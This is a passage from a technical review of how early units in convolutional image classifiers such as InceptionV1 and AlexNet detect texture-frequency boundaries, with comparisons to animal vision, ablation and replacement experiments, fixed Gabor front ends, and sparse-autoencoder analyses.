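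Because of this problem, they looked at the best and worst patches of all 256 units and judged which units responded to a contrast in blur. They counted 36 units (14%) that mainly detected blur-contrast boundaries and 16 (6%) that did so secondarily. Only 28 units had passed either criterion, so at least 24 of these 52 had failed both. Unit 115, for example, responds to sharp objects at the lower left against a blurred background at the upper right, but any amount of blur generally lowered its response to the shapes.

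The 52 units were counted by eye, and Entezari and Bair call for a quantitative measure instead. Blank areas are particularly hard to judge because they lack fine detail, just as coarse textures do. Unit 203, for example, responds to small red objects beside a featureless whitish area, which may be a contrast between objects and a blank area rather than between fine and coarse texture. The stimuli also contained no colour, and they drove the colour-sensitive half of AlexNet's units less strongly than the other half.

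With the small shapes, 11% of units in Conv3 and 9% in Conv4 met the strict criterion for blur selectivity, compared with under 3% in Conv2. Many of those in Conv3 were boundary units. In the last layer, where each unit stands for one category, 36 of the 1,000 units met the criterion with larger shapes. Their categories, such as Granny Smith apples and Shetland sheepdogs, are rounded or furry. None of the 36 was a boundary unit, which didn't surprise Entezari and Bair, because a change from sharp to blurred can help to locate almost any object in a photograph but doesn't identify it.

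### The images that drive high-low frequency detectors

Schubert and colleagues started from optimised images instead of blurred shapes. The images for the mixed3a units all have fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Optimising for variety changed only the patterns along the boundary, probably in places that have little effect on the unit's activation.

The photographs that activate unit 136 most include detailed objects in front of blurred backgrounds, such as the metal lattice of a microphone, the small feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. But the unit also responds to patterns that don't depend on a blurred background, such as the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen and the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues also found responses to changes in frequency where no object ended, and concluded that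 these units are not themselves detectors of object boundaries.

Researchers measured the units' tuning with images that had a high-frequency pattern on one side of a dividing line and a low-frequency pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the line and the ratio of the two frequencies, partly to check that the results for angle did not depend on one choice of frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. The angles span 360 degrees rather than 180 because a half turn swaps the positions of the two patterns.

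These images avoid the problem that kept AlexNet's boundary units from being detected, because the texture on each side of the boundary varies separately. Rotating an image by 180 degrees keeps the same two textures but makes different units respond, so a general preference for fine or coarse texture can't explain the responses.

### Two textures placed side by side

Earlier units could produce this selectivity in at least two ways. They might already detect a change of texture in a particular direction, in which case a mixed3a unit would only need to combine them along the boundary, and its weights from each would form a positive stripe. Alternatively, they might respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, and the mixed3a unit might add their responses on one side of the boundary and subtract them on the other.

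The weights mostly match the second plan. Most of the conv2d2 units with large weights to unit 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups of units feeding into every high-low frequency detector, arranged at different angles in different detectors. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

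They confirmed the grouping with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a table of numbers by a sum of a few simple patterns. Let $E_{u,c}(d)$ be the expanded weight to detector $u$ from conv2d2 unit $c$ at offset $d$. The approximation has the form

$$E_{u,c}(d) \approx h_c\,S^{H}_u(d) + l_c\,S^{L}_u(d), \qquad h_c \ge 0,\; l_c \ge 0.$$

The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ describe how much unit $c$ belongs to each group. The signed entries of the grids $S^{H}_u$ and $S^{L}_u$ describe where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The resulting grids are nearly opposite in sign, so where one group excites the detector, the other generally inhibits it.

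Because of this near symmetry, it matters that $h_c$ and $l_c$ cannot be negative. If $S^{L}_u = -S^{H}_u$ exactly, the formula reduces to $(h_c - l_c)\,S^{H}_u(d)$. A method that allowed negative numbers could then fit the weights with one group, in which the coarse-texture units had negative membership. Requiring nonnegative membership separates the units into two groups, each of which can be studied as if it were a single unit.

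With exact symmetry, the detector's sum before rectification is roughly

$$z_u \approx b + \sum_d S^{H}_u(d)\,\big[H(d) - L(d)\big],$$

where $H(d)$ and $L(d)$ are the total activations of the two groups at offset $d$, each unit counted by its membership. The detector compares fine with coarse texture at each position and then looks for an edge in the resulting map. Schubert and colleagues point out that the weights in each column roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, as they do in the Sobel operator.

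An idealised example uses the Sobel weights, with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), and $b = 0$. With fine texture on the left ($H = 1$, $L = 0$) and coarse texture on the right ($H = 0$, $L = 1$), the sum is 8. Uniform texture of either kind gives zero, and swapping the sides gives −8, which rectification turns into zero. Fine texture on the left beside a blank area gives 4, so a strong response to sharp objects against a blank background doesn't by itself establish a preference for coarse texture. The test is whether adding coarse texture to the blank side raises the response.

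The factorisation alone doesn't prove that the groups detect fine and coarse texture in general, rather than particular textures. Schubert and colleagues therefore optimised an image for each group, which produced generic fine texture for one and generic coarse texture for the other. They also showed each group artificial textures of a single frequency at different rotations. As they had predicted, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. Rotation had little effect on the responses.

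No single unit dominates either group. The five largest memberships range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the fine-texture group and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the coarse-texture group. Tracing the weights back one more layer, to conv2d1, gave the same two kinds of group. The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why the optimised images for the detectors show only those colours on the fine side.

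InceptionV1's design could make the factorisation look better than it should. The expanded weights already combine a step that mixes channels with one that arranges them in space, which is very similar to the form of the factorisation. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge this, but they recovered similar groups in networks without the bottleneck. They don't report how much of the weights the two groups account for.

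Schubert and colleagues describe an exception. Unit 181 in conv2d2 already responds to a contrast between textures, so its weights to detector 70 should form a positive stripe down the middle if the detector uses that contrast. Instead, the weights are positive on one side and negative on the other, like those of the fine-texture group, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. They suggest that unit 181 may respond more to fine texture in general, in which case the detector uses it as another fine-texture unit. If so, the unit's role in this circuit differs from its selectivity, and a reader would infer the wrong role from its optimised image alone.

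### How boundary detectors use them

Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b, the next layer, by how strongly they depend on the high-low frequency detectors, measured as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of each unit's weights from all the detectors. Eight of the top 20 units are boundary detectors of some kind. The high-low frequency detectors also contribute to units for bumps, divots, lines and curves, and to at least one unit each for centre-surround patterns and textures.

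Schubert and colleagues consider boundary detection by far the most important use. Eight out of 20 supports this only if the other 12 are spread over many smaller groups. The ranking also measures how strongly the units are connected, not how much the detectors contribute to their responses on photographs, which may be little even when a weight is large if its input is rarely active.

The weights give more specific evidence that these detectors help detect boundaries. Unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, has positive weights along a vertical line from detectors that respond to fine texture on the left and from those that respond to it on the right. It therefore responds whichever side has the fine texture, much as a complex Gabor unit responds whichever side of an edge is dark. Its other inputs include units for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

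Negative weights are also useful, because they let a change of texture count against a shape. They tend to come from detectors for a boundary that would cut through a region that should be continuous. In unit 314, which detects double boundaries, strong positive weights correspond to a boundary at a particular angle and strong negative weights to an uninterrupted surface. From mixed4a onwards, the detectors still contribute indirectly to detecting larger shapes.

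### The same units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, covering the full range of angles in each network. They also found candidates for three directions in a copy of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes instead of objects. The same factorisation gave a fine-texture and a coarse-texture group in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again with nearly opposite spatial weights.

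The detectors are about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and 29% to 33% of the way through the three other networks, measured as the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving one layer changes its figure by more than ten percentage points. Entezari and Bair also found boundary units in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, so the selectivity is not confined to that depth.

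In AlexNet's second layer, both groups found units that detect a change in spatial frequency. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't cite the earlier preprint, so the two descriptions appear to be independent. But nobody is known to have matched the two sets unit by unit, and they may not contain the same units. Entezari and Bair's definition is broader, because it includes curved boundaries and blank backgrounds. They counted 36 main examples among the 256 units in AlexNet's second layer, while Schubert and colleagues counted 15 among the 256 units in InceptionV1's mixed3a. The counts may differ because of the networks or because of the definitions.

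Testing Entezari and Bair's 52 units on images with fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other would help determine whether they are high-low frequency detectors. A unit meets both descriptions of such a detector if it responds to these images at one angle but not when they are rotated 180 degrees, and responds to them more strongly than to fine texture beside a blank area.

### Second-order boundaries in animal vision

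Vision scientists had been studying a closely related kind of selectivity for decades. *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* (2014) distinguishes *first-order* boundaries, where brightness changes, from *second-order* ones, where contrast, texture or some other property changes but average brightness does not.

A single linear filter can't detect a second-order boundary reliably. Suppose the left half of a row of pixels repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 and the right half is a uniform 0. A wide filter that adds up the left half and subtracts the right gives zero, because the light and dark pixels cancel. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) turns the stripes into 0, −2, 0, 2, which also averages to zero. After rectification the values are 0, 0, 0, 2, which average 0.5, while the uniform half still gives zero, so the wide filter can now detect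 the difference.

This sequence is the *filter-rectify-filter* model. According to *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* (2016), some neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys are consistent with this model and respond to boundaries in both brightness and contrast. High-low frequency detectors have the same structure. The conv2d2 units filter the image and rectify the result, and each detector's spatial weights act as the larger second filter.

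Mareschal and Baker (1998), in *A cortical locus for the processing of contrast-defined contours*, studied such neurons in cats. The orientation of the texture that drives one of these neurons may be unrelated to the orientation of the boundary. Entezari and Bair found their units consistent with this, since stripes at many angles could drive the same unit. The weak effect of rotation on InceptionV1's two texture groups is also consistent with this.

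However, a neuron's response to a boundary in contrast doesn't show that it is selective for a change in frequency. In the classic experiments, the same texture continues across the boundary and only its contrast rises or falls. A neuron that compares the amount of fine texture on its two sides would respond to this boundary, even if coarse texture had no effect on the neuron. To separate the two cases, an experiment needs textures with different frequencies and equal contrast.

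Animals may also produce this selectivity differently. *Behavioral signatures of Y-like neuronal responses in human vision* (2022) reports that cat neurons respond to contrast boundaries even when the texture flickers very fast, which suggests that the rectification happens before the cortex, probably in the retina's Y cells. In macaques, the evidence is mixed on where the brain processes texture boundaries. Contrast-modulated patterns drive neurons in early visual cortex, but Entezari and Bair cite a major study concluding that V2, the second visual area of the cortex, is probably not directly involved in encoding shapes defined by texture.

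Neurons with suitable tuning may not be the ones an animal uses to find boundaries. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* (2019) found that people gave equal weight to all parts of the image when judging the orientation of a contrast boundary. If they detected the boundary with a Gabor-shaped second filter, the areas near it should have influenced their judgements most.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse cortex

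The closest biological comparison comes from *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (*Nature Neuroscience*, February 2026). Ding, Tran and colleagues showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons in each animal, and trained convolutional networks to predict the neurons' responses. The models let them optimise images for a real neuron as if it were a unit in a network, then show the images to the same mouse.

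For each neuron, they found the image with the highest predicted response. They then generated 20 more images, as different from one another as possible, that kept at least 85% of that predicted response. Schubert and colleagues had varied their optimised images in a similar way. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, close to the prediction.

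Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. The pattern had to stay the same in one part, but different crops of a suitable texture worked about equally well in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this description with images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images made entirely from crops of a texture produced only 31%, so the fixed part is necessary for a strong response.

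The variable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part in about 77% of neurons, and lower ones in about 5%. Ding and colleagues then took photographs in which the outline of a bird had been marked, and replaced the bird and the background with gratings of equal average contrast. In three sets of images, the two gratings differed in frequency, orientation, or both. A fourth set used one grating throughout.

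Among these images, the one that each neuron would respond to most contained a boundary for 99.1% of 1,200 neurons. The boundary was in frequency alone for 39.2% of all the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single grating. Because the contrasts were equal, this comparison addresses the ambiguity in the older experiments with contrast boundaries.

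These percentages come from the model's predictions, not from showing the gratings to mice. Three of the four equally large sets contained boundaries, so a random choice would have picked an image with a boundary about 75% of the time. The observed 99.1% is still well above that, and the simulated cells show that the procedure doesn't favour boundaries automatically. The link with frequency was weaker in the bird photographs. The median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the spatial frequency was 0.09 for its variable part and −0.14 for its fixed part.

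Ding and colleagues compare their neurons with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that the feature may be common to biological and artificial vision. Both respond to a difference in frequency, but they are less alike in the textures each side responds to. InceptionV1's detectors respond to general fine texture on one side and general coarse texture on the other. The mouse neurons require a specific pattern on the fixed side, and a model that allowed both sides to vary fitted them less well. Even the variable side is selective, since replacing its texture with one from another neuron reduced the response to 74%. The high-frequency stripes in the bird images were 6 to 16 degrees of visual angle wide per cycle, which a person would consider very coarse.

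In a University of Göttingen announcement, Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, calls these responses "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". It is less certain whether mice use them that way. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) reports that mice could not learn to find an object independently of its texture, and that their visual cortex contained no signal for the object that stayed the same when the texture changed. The two results are compatible because a neuron tied to one texture can mark the edge of some objects, but detecting an edge between any two textures requires combining many such neurons.

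The wiring is also unknown in mice. Ding and colleagues used an electron-microscope reconstruction of mouse cortex to trace 706 connected pairs of neurons and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its preferred image than the sending one. This fits the idea that later cells combine the outputs of simpler ones, but it doesn't show whether the two-part neurons combine separate inputs for fine and coarse patterns, as the mixed3a units do.

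## What happens when early units are removed, replaced or fixed in advance

A unit can be selective even if the classifier doesn't depend on it. If later layers multiplied an edge detector's output by weights near zero, its tuning curve would look the same, but the detector would barely affect the classification. To find out what a network depends on, researchers have to change the network by removing units, replacing them with units that have hand-written weights, or fixing the first layer before training.

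### Removing units

*Ablation* sets a unit's output to zero or another constant and leaves the rest of the trained network unchanged. The drop in accuracy on test images measures how much the network depended on the unit.

Much of the debate about ablation concerns selectivity for categories. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) defines a unit's class selectivity as

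$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. Class selectivity turned out to be a poor predictor of how much a unit's removal hurts the network. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, likewise found that removing the most class-selective units did not consistently lower performance.

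Neither result applies directly to edge detectors. Dogs, cars and teapots all have vertical edges, so a unit sharply tuned to vertical edges can have class selectivity near zero. The 2018 paper states that it does not examine selectivity for features.

In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, Ukita (2018) measured orientation selectivity in a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Both had orientation-selective units in low and high layers. In the low layers, selectivity increased during training as test accuracy improved, and it was higher in networks with better test accuracy. Removing the selective units from the low layers substantially reduced test accuracy and made the higher layers less tolerant of shifts in the image.

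The link with test accuracy is only a correlation, since many things about a network change as it trains. The ablation is stronger evidence. It shows that the network needs those units, but not that it needs them for their orientation tuning, because selective units may also be more active than others or have larger weights to the next layer. Comparing the ablation with the removal of unselective units that have similar activity and weights would help show whether the tuning matters.

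In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a version of AlexNet with 48 first-layer kernels of 22×22 pixels. The first copy saw sharp colour photographs for 200 epochs. The second saw low-resolution grey images for the first 100 epochs and sharp colour ones for the rest, roughly as an infant's vision develops. The second copy learned more kernels that respond most strongly to coarse patterns and have little colour. It was also more likely to classify by shape when an image combined, for example, the outline of a cat with the texture of an elephant.

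Vogelsang and colleagues then removed first-layer units in order of colour sensitivity. In the second network, removing the least colour-sensitive units, less than a quarter of the total, eliminated the preference for shape. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive units had no comparable effect. Ranking the units by spatial frequency gave similar but slightly weaker results, with a larger effect from removing low-frequency units. Classification accuracy followed the same pattern, and the difference was smaller in the network with ordinary training.

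These results link a measured property of first-layer units to the behavior of the whole network. But low-frequency kernels produce larger outputs on photographs, so removing them takes away more of the signal that reaches the second layer, regardless of what that signal is used for. The contrast between the two networks is harder to explain by output size, though the second network also has more low-frequency kernels before any are removed.

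### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can make an important unit look useless when another unit does the same job. Suppose two identical edge units each output 1 at an edge, and a later unit responds whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. If either edge unit is removed, the sum is still 1 and the later unit still responds, but it stops responding if both are removed. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. This mistake is a serious possibility in early layers, where many units have neighbouring orientations and overlapping frequency bands.

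Frequency channels in a model of primary visual cortex can be largely redundant. In *Object recognition in primates* (2024), simulated simple cells in four frequency channels feed a linear classifier that distinguishes faces from other objects. The experimenters removed one or more channels and refitted the classifier to the rest. Removing any single channel made very little difference, and removing two made little difference unless they were the two highest. Either of the two highest channels alone did essentially as well as the full model.

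Refitting the later weights after an ablation shows how much useful information the remaining channels contain. Without refitting, those weights are still fitted to the missing input, so the test shows what the trained classifier was using. The two tests can give different results because a network may depend heavily on a channel that it could have learned to do without.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by giving later layers inputs that they never received in training. For example, if a unit's activation $a$ stays between 4 and 6 on photographs, and a later unit computes $z = 10 - 2a$, then $z$ normally lies between −2 and 2. Setting $a$ to zero raises $z$ to 10. Much of the resulting damage comes from that extreme value and would have occurred even if the small variations in $a$ carried no useful information. Setting $a$ to its mean of 5 instead gives $z = 0$, which is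 within the normal range.

The choice of replacement value matters when comparing families of units. A Gabor unit's output is zero at many positions in a photograph, so later layers often receive zero from it. A unit that responds to broad areas of brightness may almost never output zero, and setting it to zero may do more harm for that reason alone. Using the mean instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because later layers have also never received input from an edge unit that is slightly active everywhere, including on blank walls.

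Overall accuracy can hide damage to particular categories. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the average falls by only 0.2 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that most units' contributions are concentrated on a subset of categories. An ablation study of fur or colour units should therefore report accuracy by category, since a small overall drop might mean that the network can no longer tell dog breeds apart.

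Changing selectivity during training avoids some of these problems because the later layers can adapt. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) does this for class selectivity by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average class selectivity}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the units toward more class selectivity, and a negative one toward less. Even small increases in class selectivity significantly reduced performance, and networks could classify well with less of it than they normally learn. Using the same method with an orientation index instead of class selectivity would test whether a classifier needs sharply tuned early units or merely tends to develop them.

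### Replacing curve detectors with hand-written ones

Researchers remove a unit to test whether the network needs it, and replace it to test whether they understand what it contributes. *Curve Circuits* describes the most ambitious attempt at the second test for InceptionV1's early layers, a hand-written circuit whose units respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do.

The artificial units match the learned units less closely on more complex images. The learned units respond to curves largely regardless of colour and texture, while the artificial units handle changes in either poorly. Some of the learned weights left out of the hand-written circuit may provide this robustness. Tests with drawn curves can't show the difference because those images contain only the curve.

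Classification accuracy provides a broader test. If $A$ is the accuracy of the intact network, $A_0$ its accuracy after the curve units are gone, and $A_1$ its accuracy with the artificial ones in their place, the fraction recovered is

$$R = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A - A_0}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy is 70% with the original units, 65% with them removed and 69% with hand-written replacements. $R$ is then 0.8, which would mean that the replacements recover most of the accuracy the originals contribute on ordinary photographs. The accuracy lost on removal matters as much as the ratio. If removal lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points because other units partly take over, even a perfect replacement can recover only that 0.1, and $R$ is little guide to how good the replacement is.

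Some of the recovery may not depend on detecting curves. Zeroing the units shifts the input to every later unit that receives input from them, and any replacement with about the right average activity would undo part of that shift. A useful control is to install the same artificial units with their orientations shuffled, so that their average activity stays about the same but they respond to curves at the wrong angles. The difference in recovery between the original and shuffled artificial units would measure how much the classifier gains from correct curve detection.

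### First layers fixed before training

Fixing the first layer before training avoids giving the later layers unfamiliar inputs, because they learn from its output from the start. VOneNet (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) places a fixed model of primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary convolutional network. This front end applies Gabor filters whose properties follow the distributions found in monkey neurons, models both simple and complex cells, and adds random noise to their responses. Training adjusts only the layers behind it. These networks were more robust to altered images than the standard ones. According to AIwire (2020), the team concluded that imitating a single stage of the primate visual system more precisely was enough to produce gains at the scale of ImageNet.

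VOneNet combines several changes, so its robustness cannot be attributed to orientation tuning alone. Noise during training can by itself make a network more tolerant of small changes in its input. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) also fixed biologically inspired filters in the first stage, in particular banks of Gabor filters. Their networks tolerated noise better than standard networks and were about 20–35% more accurate on types of image not seen in training.

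Morita and Okuno tested whether Gabor filters help when the training images cover few conditions. They photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances and five heights, producing 8,400 grey images. They trained each network on the images from one distance and tested it on those from the other three. The Gabor front end filters the image at four orientations and splits each result into its positive and negative parts, so it contains the opposite-sign pairs that first layers usually learn. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four training distances and five runs at each distance.

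| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases | Two phases and two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.06 | 88.24 | 91.08 | 94.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.37 | 86.43 | 87.57 | 88.85 |
| AlexNet | 61.92 | 66.04 | 66.33 | 68.59 |

Morita and Okuno found that only AlexNet, the shallowest of the three networks, improved with every set of filters, while the other two showed no significant difference. ResNet18's average gain of 2.3 points with two scales comes mostly from one distance, 47 cm, where accuracy rose from 83.47% to 91.36%. With filters of one phase, the same network dropped from 90.93% to 80.10% when trained at the closest distance, so a poorly chosen fixed layer can reduce accuracy by more than a good one improves it.

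Using two scales makes sense for this task. Moving the camera from 39.5 to 62 cm shrinks an object's image by a factor of about 1.6, which shifts its spatial frequencies up by roughly two thirds of an octave. The two filter wavelengths, 5.66 and 8 pixels, are half an octave apart, so a pattern that suits one filter up close may suit the other from further away. However, the two-scale front end also uses a different phase at each scale, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of phase.

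Morita and Okuno also trained a linear classifier on the output of each block of ResNet18. With Gabor filters, accuracy peaked at an earlier block. The filters seem to handle processing that the first few blocks would otherwise have to learn, which is consistent with the larger benefit for AlexNet. Morita and Okuno did not compare Gabor filters with other kinds of fixed filters, so their results can't show that the Gabor shape matters.

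Chowers and Weiss fixed the first layer of their deep networks at random values without harming performance. In 2023, Gavrikov and Keuper reported that many modern networks reach high accuracy even when all their spatial kernels keep their random initial values, as long as the networks can learn 1×1 convolutions that combine the kernels' outputs.

This doesn't mean that such networks manage without edge detectors. If nothing non-linear comes between the two steps, a weighted sum of the outputs of random kernels $r_1, \dots, r_m$ is the output of a single kernel,

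$$K = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, r_j.$$

With nine random 3×3 kernels, training can almost always choose $a_j$ to make $K$ any 3×3 kernel, including a Sobel operator. The network therefore still detects edges, even though the individual kernels look like noise. Making any 11×11 kernel in the same way takes 121 random kernels. This fits Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that learning the kernels themselves helps more as they get larger.

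The experiments with fixed layers show that a classifier doesn't need to learn its first-layer kernels. They don't show whether it needs oriented filters somewhere, because later layers can build them from the outputs of a random first layer. A stricter test would use fixed kernels that can't be combined into oriented ones, such as round spots of different sizes centred on the same pixel, and prevent later layers from comparing neighbouring positions. But that network would also lose most of its ability to recognise shapes.

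### Which frequencies the whole network relies on

Other experiments change the images instead of the units. Subramanian and colleagues (2023) added noise to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how much it impaired recognition. Noise badly impaired human recognition within a band one octave wide and had little effect outside it. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the human band at 28 to 56 cycles per image, which corresponds to stripes with periods of 8 to 4 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

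Subramanian and colleagues also found that the properties of a network's band correlate with its robustness to *adversarial* images, which contain tiny changes calculated to cause a mistake. Shao and colleagues tested whether reliance on particular frequencies causes that robustness. They used networks whose last layer before the output had been trained to resemble activity in areas of the human visual cortex, since these networks resist adversarial changes better than ordinary ones. To measure reliance, they generated adversarial changes for each network and measured how their power was spread over frequencies. The total size of the changes is limited, so their power should be concentrated at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive.

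Across these networks and several controls, the rank correlation between robustness and the increase in reliance on a frequency band was 0.98 for the human band, 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, and −0.81 for the finest band, 56 to 112 cycles per image. On their own, these correlations suggest that relying on the human band makes a network robust.

Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories and pushed them to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases of all frequencies outside the chosen band, which destroys the structure at those frequencies but keeps their power. Networks pushed towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Networks pushed towards the human band were less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Pushing towards both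 bands also reduced robustness.

In a further test, Shao and colleagues randomised only one frequency band. Disrupting the human band reduced robustness, but disrupting frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it more. They conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations.

The conclusion is more secure for low frequencies than for the human band. The mask that protected the human band during training is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a stated centre of 4.5 octaves and a standard deviation of 0.4246. If those are octaves above one cycle per image, as the formula implies, the centre is at $2^{4.5} \approx 23$ cycles and the mask is above half its height only from 16 to 32 cycles. The training procedure would then have scrambled much of the band from 28 to 56 cycles that the mask was meant to protect. Shao and colleagues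 found that reliance on the targeted range rose, but the test would be more convincing with a mask centred near 40 cycles.

### Why early tuning doesn't give the network's band

A network can rely on frequencies too low for any first-layer unit to be tuned to, so its band is more than the sum of its early units' tuning curves. Shao and colleagues' experiments include patterns below 3.5 cycles per image, which have periods of more than 64 pixels. ResNet-18's first-layer kernels are 7 pixels wide, so each covers at most about a ninth of a cycle, too little to be tuned to such a pattern. The network's reliance on these patterns can still be measured and changed. Later layers detect them by combining first-layer outputs from distant positions.

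A unit's preferred frequency may not be the one that contributes most to its output. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) has a gain of 2 at a period of 4 pixels and only 0.2 at a period of 64. In photographs, however, a component with a period of 64 pixels typically has about 16 times the amplitude of one with a period of 4. Multiplying gain by relative amplitude gives 3.1 for the coarse component and 2 for the fine one. If tested with gratings of equal contrast, the unit would appear tuned to fine stripes, even though much of its response to a photograph would come from coarse shading.

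The task also changes which frequencies are useful, even when the filters stay the same. In the model of visual cortex with four fixed channels, the two lowest-frequency channels were enough to distinguish faces from other objects when everything appeared at one size and angle on a grey background. According to *Object recognition in primates*, these channels became less useful as the images varied more. Only the classifier's weights differed between the two cases.

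A normal network also does not necessarily rely on the usable information at a given frequency. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, cites evidence that classifiers can reach high accuracy on images without low frequencies, even though these images look mostly like noise to people. A network given the full image may ignore the high-frequency information because the coarse shapes are easier to use.

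Kihara and colleagues trained one network on both labels and the outputs of an event-camera network. Its adjacent first-layer weights were about as correlated as those of the normal network, but it withstood high-frequency noise better. It also lost less accuracy when the photographs were made grey, falling from 69.7% to 64.6%, while the normal network fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. The correlation is averaged over all the kernels, so it could miss a change in a few important ones, but the results are what one would expect if training had mainly changed how later layers use a similar set of early filters.

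## Whether single units are the right thing to sort into families

The 2020 survey of InceptionV1 sorted individual units, an obvious choice because each has its own weights and activation. But a layer might represent some properties of an image through combinations of units. If so, the survey would have missed members of some families, and some of its uncategorised units would have no single description. Since 2024, researchers have studied the network again with methods that look for such combinations.

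### More features than units

Polysemantic units respond to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A feature is any property of the image that the layer represents, such as a curve at a particular angle.

Suppose a layer represents three features with two units. Feature A activates only the first unit, feature B activates only the second, and feature C activates both, at 0.71 each when its strength is 1. Both units are polysemantic, since each responds to two features. If only one feature is present, a later layer can still identify it from the ratio of the two activations. But if A and B occur together at a strength of 0.71 each, the activations are the same as for C alone. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning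 that few are present at any position.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of a layer's activations at one position, $x$, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, a fixed combination of units, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the directions, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

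$$\Big\|x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

This is close to the objective that Olshausen and Field used for image patches, with a layer's activations in place of pixels. The second term is the penalty that keeps most $f_i$ at zero. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$.

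In the example with two units, the penalty for activations of (0.71, 0.71) is 1.41 if A and B represent them and 1 if C does. The penalty therefore favours C, which is wrong if the image contains A and B. Sparsity is an assumption of the method, and the researcher also chooses the number of directions.

### New curve detectors and a unit split into parts

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the network's five early layers. The autoencoders had twice as many directions as units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the two Inception modules, mixed3a and mixed3b. She used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

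The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, totalling 5 billion activations over about 500 passes. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations to save computing time. This probably gives less weight to smooth and blurred regions, which could matter for features that respond to coarse content. She also corrected her software copy of InceptionV1, because small differences in a normalisation step had changed its behaviour significantly.

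One learned direction in conv2d1 responds to brightness gradients. Its largest contributor is unit 44, which the survey could not categorise and which appears to be quite polysemantic. The autoencoder splits unit 44 among directions for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The survey had found all of these kinds of pattern in the early layers, so the unit may have looked unclassifiable because it contributes to several families at once.

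Even a unit with a reasonable description can be split further. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to separate it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Gorton checked such descriptions against photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the highest.

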